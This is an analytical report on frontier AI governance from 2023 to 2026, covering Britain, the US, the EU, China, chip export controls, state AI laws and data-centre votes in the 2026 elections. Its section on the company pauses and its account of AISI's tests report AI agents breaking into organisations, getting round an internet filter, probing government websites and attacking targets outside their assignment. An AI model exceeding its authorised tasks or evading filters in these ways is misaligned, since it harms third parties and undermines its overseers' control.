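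Some of his reasons for optimism were already shaky. He thought AI companies were probably not lobbying much harder than biotechnology firms had in the 1990s, but expected that this might change quickly. A single successful campaign also can't show how often such campaigns succeed, though he looked more briefly at other technologies. He studied only whether protest works, not whether it is right. When a reader complained that he had left out the scientific consensus, he agreed that Europe had over-regulated GM crops, but said worries about AI seemed better founded.

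Harrison acknowledged that the two mechanisms that did most against GM crops in Europe are hard to reproduce for AI. Supermarkets could drop GM ingredients at little cost, but no retailer stands between an AI developer and its users in the same way, and he doubted that boycotts would sway companies willing to lose money for years. European campaigners also needed only a few governments to block an approval. If an American state restricted the training of frontier models, the companies might just move to Texas, and the EU AI Act leaves member states little room to set stricter rules. Neither the United States nor the EU put new frontier models to an approval vote that a few determined governments could block.

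## Government oversight of frontier AI, 2023–2026

No company needs a licence to release a frontier model in Britain, the United States or the European Union, but all three have hired people to test such models since 2023. In June 2026 the US government briefly forced the developer Anthropic to withdraw two of its models. China requires companies to register AI services before offering them to the public, mainly to control their content. These governments differ greatly in which of the five parts of state capacity they have: information, expertise, money, legal authority and enforcement.

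### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. Its researchers test frontier models, often before release, for abilities such as hacking. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way and with attracting strong technical staff for less than companies would pay. Institutes in several other countries use its testing software.

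AISI is well funded by government standards, but not by those of the biggest AI developers. Chatham House points out that its original budget, £100 million over two years, was less than the biggest developers spend in a week. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

Its test results in 2026 were worrying. In September it reported on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, which it had tested before release with the company's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment, without being asked, by tampering with software they relied on. The figure for an earlier OpenAI model was 6.3%. The increase is large, though we can't infer from simulations without safeguards how often the released version would do this.

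The AI Security Institute found that the best recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, did about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If officials blocked the release of a closed model because it was too good at hacking, they might gain only a few months before someone published a similar open-weight one, though that would give software companies some time to fix the flaws it could exploit.

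Experts at the AI Security Institute (AISI) can get a prime minister's attention. On 29 November AISI (2026) wrote to Andy Burnham that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though it was highly uncertain about this. The next day he quoted the warning to a parliamentary committee and said he wanted a G20 agreement on AI in 2027. But he had other influences too. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that hackers using AI had forced the work and pensions ministry to take services offline the week before. Burnham also told the committee that it was "unbelievable" how quickly the issue's salience had grown since July.

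AISI has no authority to demand a model from a company or stop a release, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that only legislation could change this. In September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. Politico's sources were two anonymous people, one of them a senior US official, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* points out that British ministers never confirmed a general loss of access. AISI did say, however, that no organisation outside the United States had Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

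Seventeen days after Politico's story, newspapers reported that the restriction had ended. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* calls the reversal a win for Burnham. His AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was more cautious, saying a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Britain had spent three years building expertise, and a request from another government was apparently enough to stop its experts from using it.

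### The American testing centre

The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute, within the Commerce Department, in the same month as Britain. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, after Trump ordered officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects Congress to ask how the centre's mission has changed along with its name.

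The US centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and since then the head of the parent institute has also been the centre's acting director. The centre has stopped publishing its test results.

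Two former officials said the White House had recently become involved in supervising the centre's staff. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that three senior officials would move there and that a White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics fear that political staff will soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money. Either could happen, and outsiders will find it hard to tell which while the results stay secret.

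CAISI has access to important models. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI among the companies that had agreed to let CAISI test their models. As in Britain, these agreements are voluntary.

### The White House framework

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would limit the release of its Mythos Preview model because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic's warning alarmed officials in an administration that had mostly opposed AI regulation, and it put the matter on the agenda.

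The resulting order became weaker during drafting. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an early draft would have made testing before release mandatory. A later version gave the government up to 90 days to review a model. Trump called off the signing in May, saying he worried about American companies' lead over China. The order he signed on 2 June asks for up to 30 days. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes a clause that rules out any mandatory licensing.

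On the day the order was signed, OpenAI published a paper calling for mandatory tests of the most powerful models. The Decoder suggests that OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons, because compulsory reviews would favour large companies and might shut cheap Chinese models out of the American market. Some AI companies may nonetheless have lobbied for a weaker order.

Under the scheme described in Mondaq's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review Of AI Models*, security agencies are to develop a secret benchmark of cyber capabilities, and a model that scores above a threshold counts as a "covered frontier model". Its developer can give the government early access, and officials then help choose the "trusted partners" who may use the model before everyone else. By 3 August, an official had told reporters that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump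 administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Five weeks later, the White House still hadn't published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

In mid-June, while officials were still writing this voluntary scheme, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company switched the models off for everyone.

 

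Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that Amazon and other companies had warned officials about jailbreaks, ways of getting round a model's safeguards. On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the remaining restrictions. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that his staff had worked closely with Anthropic to approve Fable 5, according to International Business Times UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out*. But Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026) says the government never told the company why it had imposed the controls.

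American officials can stop a frontier model even without a licensing law. They did it with export law, which governs foreigners' access and barely addresses whether a model is safe for Americans to use.

The Cato Institute complained in November that the White House had applied its evaluation framework arbitrarily and unfairly, citing the government's treatment of Anthropic. It wants a clear legal threshold for shutting down a model, and wants officials to have to persuade a judge first. One possible threshold is the definition of catastrophic risk in Anthropic's draft bill, which covers risks that contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage.

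The institute has some grounds to suspect that officials singled Anthropic out, because the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, during a contract dispute between the two. But the June order came before the framework was final, and Mythos was unusually good at hacking. To settle the question, we would have to compare how officials treated similar models from other companies. Nobody outside government can do that properly while the threshold is classified and the framework unpublished.

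### The September accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on AI safety. The companies promised to evaluate their models internally, hire independent auditors and have their boards oversee safety. The accord is not legally binding, and ABC News reports that the administration hasn't said how it will check whether the companies comply. The companies had also made voluntary promises to President Biden.

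A few days later Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The group has 120 days to recommend policies, including on how companies report security breaches, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. Its recommendations are therefore due around the beginning of February 2027.

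*Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of public records that could confirm implementation of fewer than 40% of 45 federal AI requirements, though some agencies may have complied without leaving a public record. It also describes how a 2024 memorandum required agencies to notify people affected by their use of AI, and how its replacement dropped that requirement a year later. Agencies still had to keep lists of their AI systems, but these lists help officials more than they help people who want to challenge a decision.

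### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives officials the legal authority that AISI lacks. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

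The Commission does not appear to have announced any fine or withdrawal under these powers by the end of November. Four months is a short time, and officials would normally start with private requests for information, so the lack of announcements is weak evidence of how strict they will be. Developers also have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

The EU has meanwhile delayed other parts of the Act. A package of amendments called the Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, the new date is August 2028. The Omnibus did not postpone the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. It also added bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate imagery, which will apply from December 2026. Public anger over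 sexualised images made with xAI's chatbot Grok probably helped bring about those bans.

Chatham House attributes the EU's retreat to industry pressure, fear of an American backlash and worries about economic growth. The digital industry reportedly spent $175 million on lobbying in Brussels in 2025, over 50% more than four years earlier. It is unclear how much this lobbying achieved, because several governments wanted weaker rules for their own reasons. France and Germany, for example, pressed for lighter duties on AI models while the EU was negotiating the AI Act.

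Chatham House also rightly stresses that the code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary and so vulnerable to political pressure. Most major developers have signed the code, but it is only one way of complying with the Act, which companies must obey whether or not they follow the code.

### China

Since August 2023, a Chinese company that offers a generative AI service to the public has usually had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the national internet regulator. The regulator had registered about 300 services by the end of 2024. These requirements give it something close to the approval power that Western governments lack. But the assessments mostly cover political and other forbidden content, and there is little public evidence that officials use them to look for the dangers AISI tests for.

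Companies and scholars seem to have influenced these rules. The April 2023 draft would have made developers guarantee that their training data was accurate. The final version, issued after a public consultation, only required them to take effective measures to improve the data's quality, and it exempted systems that the public can't use.

On 15 July 2026, China began to regulate AI services that imitate human personalities, such as chatbot companions. The draft rules had required services to remind users to take a break after two hours and to have a person take over the conversation if a user threatened suicide. The *South China Morning Post* reported that ByteDance and Alibaba planned to disable custom human-like agents before the rules took effect. Large companies apparently expected the government to enforce the rules.

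The Chinese public's influence is harder to judge. People can't vote the government out or freely organise a national campaign, but officials respond to some complaints. In 2020 a magazine described how delivery companies' algorithms pushed riders to drive dangerously fast, and many readers were outraged. Rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since 2022, require such companies to protect workers' rights. But the government also decides which complaints can spread, so the public may have influence mainly on subjects officials are willing to hear about.

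The Cyberspace Administration sometimes publishes enforcement figures. In 2025 it said it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products in a campaign against misuse. No independent party has checked that number, and it gives little information about the companies training the most capable models.

| | Britain | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Information** | Voluntary access to models | Voluntary access to models | Right to demand documents and test models | Compulsory registration and assessments |
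| **Expertise** | Strong testing institute | Small centre with no permanent head | Specialist office, little tested | Strongest on online content |
| **Money** | About $80 million a year, with more promised | $10 million a year for the centre | About €1 billion for the whole Act | Little public information |
| **Authority** | No power to block a release | No licensing, but broad export powers | Can restrict or withdraw models | Can refuse registration |
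| **Enforcement** | None over releases | Two models withdrawn for about two weeks | No known fines by November 2026 | Frequent on content, little known on frontier risks |

### Chip exports as a test of capacity

Chips should be easier to control than software because they are physical objects, training a frontier model takes a great many of them, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones. Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department has required licences to export the most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia responded by designing slightly weaker chips that fell outside the rules, and the department tightened the rules in October 2023.

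In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites licensing records that a Republican committee chairman released in November 2026. By 11 May 2026 the administration had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including Tencent and Alibaba, both now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by that date, and Nvidia said it had since halted H200 shipments to China.

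Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for months before the December decision. The lobbying is well documented, but the claim that it caused the decision is an inference. Officials could also have believed that selling older chips would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, and Trump said the government would take a quarter of the revenue.

The allegations about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company that was a major Nvidia customer, are more serious. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating whether it had smuggled restricted chips to China. According to The New York Times, the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025, after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. The Justice Department can bring criminal charges and might be the right place for a serious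 smuggling case, so the transfer doesn't prove improper influence. House Democrats are also investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family affected his decisions, but so far they have only raised the question.

The government acted quickly once the matter became a scandal. On 29 October the Times reported that US intelligence officials believed a former Megaspeed executive with close ties to Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres abroad. A week later it put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies can sell them.

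The department could have listed Megaspeed earlier, and its agents had suspected the company for at least a year. The department may have needed more evidence, but the timing suggests that publicity prompted the listing. The pressure came from journalists and from members of Congress in both parties, who had just been through an election. There was no sign of a mass movement on chip exports. Trump remained a powerful ally of Nvidia throughout. Huang had resigned on 12 November, and the board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump personally lobbied the directors.

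### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their most advanced work without any public order from a government. The trouble began in July, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

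| Date in 2026 | What the company stopped | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI: internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls | It couldn't rule out that Astra had critical cyber abilities |
| 18 August | OpenAI: two weeks of training for models it planned to release; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | The Hugging Face attack |
| 31 August | Anthropic: external cyber tests and, for several weeks, some riskier training | Its models' breaches of three organisations |
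| By 25 September | OpenAI: other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent in training got round an internet filter |
| 28 September | OpenAI: the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to the *Wall Street Journal* | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised tasks in internal tests |

The dates are when the pauses were announced or reported, and some had started earlier. News organisations disagree about the reason for the late September pause. The Press Trust of India linked it to the agent that got round the filter, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

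The companies' own findings best explain most of these decisions. Each pause followed an incident or a test result, and several covered the particular kind of work that had gone wrong. OpenAI stopped the training run with the evasive agent before the public knew about the incident, so public anger over it can't have been the reason. But the companies did not find everything themselves. Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, was the first to disclose it.

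Officials may have influenced the companies indirectly. Axios reported that the Federal Trade Commission had begun investigating AI developers before OpenAI admitted its part in the attack. The government had also just forced two of Anthropic's models offline. Both companies therefore had reason, as the biologists at Asilomar had, to show that they could control their own systems. Internal messages from July and August would show how much this mattered, but they aren't public.

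There is less evidence that the public caused the pauses. No strike, boycott or vote had stopped the companies' training runs, and neither company presented its pause as a response to protest. But many people were anxious about AI by then, and a company that hopes to sell shares or avoid new laws has to care about that.

| Stage | US evaluation framework | Chip measures of November 2026 | Company pauses |
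|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview | Journalists, then members of Congress | Hugging Face and the companies' own staff |
| Decision | Trump | Commerce Department | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Content | White House and security agencies | Commerce Department | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Enforcement | Voluntary | Commerce Department | The companies themselves |
| Time | 4 months from the warning | Under 4 weeks from the first report | Days to weeks after each incident |

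The companies also decided when to start again. OpenAI resumed its largest training run on 28 August and began releasing Astra six days later, although it had classified the model's cyber abilities as critical. By late September it was pausing again, and it said it would resume only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place, but no regulator had to agree. At the end of November, Polish Express's *Burnham apeluje o globalne działania dotyczące AI. Sytuacja jest alarmująca* reported that Anthropic was delaying its next model for safety checks.

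## Data centres, state AI laws and the 2026 elections in the United States

While the White House relied on voluntary tests and an unenforceable accord, California and New York passed binding laws on frontier models, and dozens of towns voted to restrict data centres. In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress after many of them campaigned against data centres. But voters complained mostly about electricity bills, noise and water, while the laws on frontier models came from a few state legislators and small advocacy groups.

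### The fight over federal pre-emption

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Federal pre-emption usually replaces state laws with a national rule, but this bill contained none. Technology companies had complained about following fifty sets of rules, but forty attorneys general and seventeen Republican governors objected to losing their states' powers.

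On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete the ban on state AI laws. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians. She negotiated a five-year version of the ban with Ted Cruz, its main supporter, then withdrew from the deal and proposed the deletion. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since even Cruz voted to delete the ban once he knew he would lose. Child-safety campaigners helped to defeat it, but so did state officials defending their own authority, so the vote was only partly a victory for popular pressure.

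Supporters tried to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill that autumn and failed again. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order instead. Sanders and Schneier, in *As the US midterms approach, AI is going to emerge*, accuse him of siding with industry lobbyists by threatening states with lawsuits and funding cuts. But a president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the administration still had to persuade judges or Congress.

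In June 2026 the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would give developers federal safety duties. Critics say it would also limit what states can do, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* Since the election, the National Law Review has considered pre-emption by Congress much less likely, because Democrats generally want federal rules to be a minimum that states may exceed.

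### Who wrote the state laws

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote California's SB 1047. Advocacy groups worried about AI risks sponsored the bill, several large AI companies and investors lobbied against it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. They recommended more transparency, and Wiener used their report to write a milder bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025.

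SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who reveal dangers, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. Wiener and the advocacy groups put the issue on the agenda and kept it there after the veto, but the governor's experts and the companies' objections influenced much of the bill's content.

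State Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes wrote New York's RAISE Act, which requires frontier developers to publish information about their safety protocols and disclose breaches. The legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul demanded changes that brought it close to California's law and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. She signed it in December, shortly after Trump's order and despite his threats.

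The National Law Review expects laws in California, New York, Colorado, Texas and Illinois to continue to set the standard companies must meet. The Cato Institute counts more than 1,000 AI bills in the last two state legislative sessions. It objects that a California or New York rule on model development can in effect become a national one, because developers don't build a separate model for each state. That is a reasonable objection to letting a few states decide, but it also explains why the California and New York laws matter beyond those states.

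### Local refusal and the Texas pause

Data centres gave people who disliked AI something nearby to oppose. Isabel Nissley's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (WVXU, 2026) describes residents who were already short of money and feared the centres would raise their electricity bills. Others worried about noise, pollution and water, or resented officials for telling them little about planned projects. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces much of the movement to Memphis, where Black-led groups had challenged pollution from an xAI facility.

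Opponents of data centres had already been fairly successful before the elections. Data Center Watch, which tracks local disputes, estimated that local opposition blocked or delayed $98 billion of projects in the second quarter of 2025. That total includes projects that were only delayed, so it overstates how much investment the opponents prevented.

The clearest example of a politician changing his mind is Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who promised in 2025 that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026, facing re-election and a public backlash, he announced that Texas would stop issuing new permits for data centres. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that the advocacy group Public Citizen then found the state still issuing some permits, and that officials shut down the automatic permit system in response. Abbott's Democratic opponent,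 Gina Hinojosa, who beat him in November, had called the halt a pause "in name only" and promised a real moratorium.

Popular pressure had forced Abbott's decision, but outsiders still had to check whether his own officials were carrying it out.

### Counting the ballot measures

News organisations have published several totals for the local votes on data centres. The best count for 3 November is 40 of 41 against data centres, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). Six earlier votes in 2026 went the same way, which brings the total to the 46 of 47 reported in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026). The figure of 44 of 45 comes from a count of the same 47 measures with two results still missing, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*.

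On 1 December, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, approved two measures to finance a data centre, bringing the total for the year to 46 of 49. Hollis, Maine, and Mandan, North Dakota, were due to vote later that month.

Ohio held 21 of the 41 November votes, in 18 communities. All 21 went against data centres, and 11 of them were full or partial bans. Nationally, the 41 measures varied a great deal:

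| Measure on 3 November | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on all data centres | 5 | Approved |
| Ban on large data centres, or with narrow exceptions | 12 | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Approved |
| Zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Approved |
| Advisory question opposing data centres | 2 | Approved |
| Advisory question supporting data centres | 7 | Rejected |
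| Rezoning, permitted land use or terms with a developer | 6 | Rejected |
| Stricter review of large developments | 1 | Rejected |

Only nine of these questions were purely advisory, like New Jersey's 1982 vote on a nuclear freeze. However, Capital B overstates the anti-data-centre results by describing every one as a ban or a halt to all planned facilities. It also repeats a campaign group's claim that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1, without giving the underlying figures.

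The only November result that favoured the industry was in Harwood, North Dakota, where residents voted 325 to 105 against stricter reviews. Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, notes that the proposal would not have affected the large data centre the town had already approved. In Clarksville, about 65% of the roughly 1,000 people who voted approved the financing. Construction had begun before the vote. The developer, Serverfarm, had also given $150,000 to the school district, and one opponent thought this had helped to win people over, according to Arkansas Advocate's *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (2026).

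Perhaps residents become less willing to fight a data centre once they think it is coming anyway, as many French people did with nuclear power. But two small towns are little evidence, and people in Piqua, Ohio, banned large data centres and recalled three city commissioners, including the mayor, a year after the commission approved one for Meta.

### After the votes

Some officials resisted holding a vote. In Trenton, Ohio, residents collected 336 valid signatures for a ban on data centres, equal to more than a quarter of the number who had voted in the previous city election but only about 4% of registered voters. The city council refused to certify the petition. The Ohio Supreme Court then ordered the city to put the ban on the ballot (Court News Ohio, *Trenton Must Place Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election Ballot*, 2026), and it passed with 80% of the vote.

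Winning a vote didn't always stop construction. Residents of Sprigg Township, Ohio, spent much of 2026 trying to pause work on an Amazon data centre. They organised a zoning committee, drafted rules and won approval for them in November with 53% of the vote. At the trustees' next meeting, the committee asked for a one-year moratorium. The trustees took no action and left by the back door while people shouted at them, according to WCPO's *Adams County data center moratorium hits trustee roadblock during raucus meeting* (2026). One trustee said he wanted time to consider the request. Amazon's lawyers had already announced that the company would seek permission under the new rules to continue building.

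State law often protects projects that officials have already approved (National Law Review, *Data Centers on the Ballot*, 2026). Nissley expects most of Ohio's permitted projects to go ahead, so the new bans will mainly affect future ones.

Some campaigners have tried to make it harder for later officials to reverse a ban. One Kansas community passed a ten-year ban on centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The campaign group Conserve Ohio wants a state constitutional amendment banning data centres above 25 megawatts. Henry reports in *Ohio proposed constitutional amendment to ban data centers* that the proposal missed the 2026 ballot and that the group is now aiming for 2027.

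The industry responded with promises and a hint that it might leave. WVXU's *Ohio's midterm elections pushed back on data centers* (2026) quotes a spokesman for the Data Center Coalition, who hopes to persuade towns to remove their bans but mentions that Ohio could "send us to other states". Another industry group published a voluntary "Good Actor Pledge" to pay for the power its members use and to limit their use of water. The pledge addresses much of what residents had complained about.

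### AI money in the elections

Technology investors and executives launched the super PAC Leading the Future in August 2025 with more than $100 million, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62*. A super PAC can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. The funders include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. They wanted lighter regulation and, ideally, for Congress to override state laws.

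Two former members of Congress, a Democrat and a Republican, founded Public First Action to oppose them and support AI safeguards. Its money also came largely from the industry, and The New Republic reports that Anthropic gave it $40 million in 2026. The contest between the two networks was therefore partly a dispute between AI companies about regulation, although each side also had supporters who didn't work for an AI company.

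The first big test was Bores's campaign for Congress in New York's 12th district. Leading the Future's Democratic affiliate spent millions against him, and an affiliate of Public First Action supported him. He lost the Democratic primary in June 2026.

Bores lost, as Leading the Future wanted, but how much the super PAC's money contributed is unclear. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that supports AI safety laws, told Axios in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores had been polling in single digits before the super PAC got involved. The attacks may have made Bores better known and helped him raise money, though Calvin has a motive to call them a failure. The effect on other politicians is even less certain, because a legislator considering an AI bill might focus on Bores's loss or on how much better he did than anyone had expected.

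By September, one campaigner quoted in The New Republic thought Leading the Future had mostly stopped spending while it looked for a new strategy. IBTimes Australia's *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress* reports that Leading the Future lost the only competitive race it entered, in South Carolina, and that groups favouring AI safety did well. Wiener, whom Public First Action had supported, won a seat in the House.

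Other campaigns spent far more on advertising about data centres than either network had started with. Candidates and outside groups bought $173 million of it during the general election, almost all of it negative. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown called his opponent, Senator Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". Brown won by 50% to 45.1%, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026).

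Lau and colleagues report that Democrats finished with at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Democrats also gained the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, all with candidates who had promised tougher rules for data centres. A victory that large probably had several causes, so the result alone is weak evidence of how much AI mattered to voters.

### What the exit polls measured

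NBC News asked voters how much AI and data centres had mattered in their choice for Congress. Of those asked, 23% said they were a "crucial" factor and 33% a "major" one, which add up to the 56% that many reports quote. Because the question combined AI with data centres, the answers don't show whether a voter fears superintelligence or is angry about an electricity bill.

A voter could also describe every issue on the list as major. AI looks much less important in polls that asked people to rank issues. The Cato Institute cites a *New York Times*/Siena poll from October in which fewer than 1% called AI and data centres the most important issue in their vote. A Gallup poll put them tenth out of eleven, ahead of only climate change. In several of NBC's own exit polls, AI came last, behind issues such as the cost of living and corruption. The Cato Institute opposes most AI regulation and has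 reason to emphasise these numbers, but other organisations collected them.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) gives another reason for caution. In its exit poll, most Republicans said they opposed a new data centre in their area, yet they mostly voted Republican. Similarly, many Americans in 1984 supported a nuclear freeze but voted for Reagan. The NBC result may also partly reflect loyalty to a candidate, since someone who already liked Brown might call data centres important because he kept talking about them.

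Politicians' behaviour is better evidence of salience than the 56%. Campaigns don't usually spend $173 million on an issue they think voters will ignore. Abbott and the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, both dropped their support for data centres before the election, but still lost. The day after the vote, Josh Hawley of Missouri became the most senior Republican to support a national moratorium, according to The Week's *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (2026). These politicians must have thought the issue could change some votes, even if few people ranked it first.

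### Does refusing a data centre govern AI?

The kinds of measure that Americans voted on in November 2026 did not concern how developers train, test or release models. If Ohio passes its constitutional amendment, for example, a company that had planned to train a model near Columbus might train it in Malaysia instead. People in Ohio would keep their farmland and perhaps pay less for electricity, but the model would have the same abilities and go through the same safety tests.

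Companies have already talked about building elsewhere. According to The Week's summary, Politico thinks that the results are unlikely to stop the spread of data centres but could make them more expensive, and that Meta, Alphabet and Amazon may turn to states with fewer restrictions. Google has announced a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia. The Cato Institute mentions this as a consequence of the backlash but gives no evidence that the votes caused it. Restrictions on new sites also make existing ones more valuable, so companies that built early may benefit from bans in neighbouring areas.

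The bans don't single out AI either. Data centres still do more cloud computing than AI work, although AI is the main reason for building new ones.

The opposing argument is that developers need enormous amounts of computing power and can move easily only while few places refuse them. Few places can soon supply the land, grid connection and hundreds of megawatts of electricity that a large training site needs. Goldman Sachs warned investors after the election that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the data-centre capacity that companies planned to add in the United States, though it did not forecast that this capacity would be lost. If Texas stopped new construction and several other large states followed, American developers would probably have to slow down.

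Investors seem to have taken the threat seriously but not to have expected a collapse. The day after the election, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell by about 9%, while Nvidia's fell by only 1.5%. Investors may have expected companies to buy nearly as many chips and install them elsewhere. A single day's prices can't establish that, especially with a scandal about Nvidia's chief executive in the news.

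Delay would make AI safer only if somebody used the extra time to test models or write rules. Towns could in principle demand such work, because they have something the companies want, as the Lancashire millworkers did. A council might approve a site only if the owner accepted independent safety audits, though a court might find that this condition exceeded the council's powers over land. So far, residents have bargained over matters they can check for themselves. The village of Perry, Ohio, for example, now requires developers who want tax breaks to provide a financial guarantee for the jobs and revenue they promise.

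These residents can obstruct construction, as American opponents of nuclear power could, but rules for the models themselves still have to come from a legislature.

Local campaigns against data centres may have helped to elect a Congress more willing to act on AI. Abdul El-Sayed, the new Democratic senator from Michigan, campaigned against data centres and also wants to ban superintelligence. William Lawrence, a new House member from the same state, made opposition to local data centres central to his campaign and called for a pause in AI development. Anger about land and electricity may have moved frontier models up the agenda.

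| Stage | California's SB 53 | Piqua's data-centre ban | Texas permit pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Wiener and advocacy groups | Residents, after a Meta project | Local opposition before an election |
| Decision | Legislature and governor | Voters | Governor Abbott |
| Content | Wiener, using advice from the governor's experts | Residents, with help from a statewide campaign | State officials |
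| Enforcement | Attorney general | City officials, under new leaders | State officials, after Public Citizen found lapses |
| Time | 19 months from the first bill | 12 months from approval of the project | About a year from Abbott's promise to welcome AI |

### What the new Congress can do

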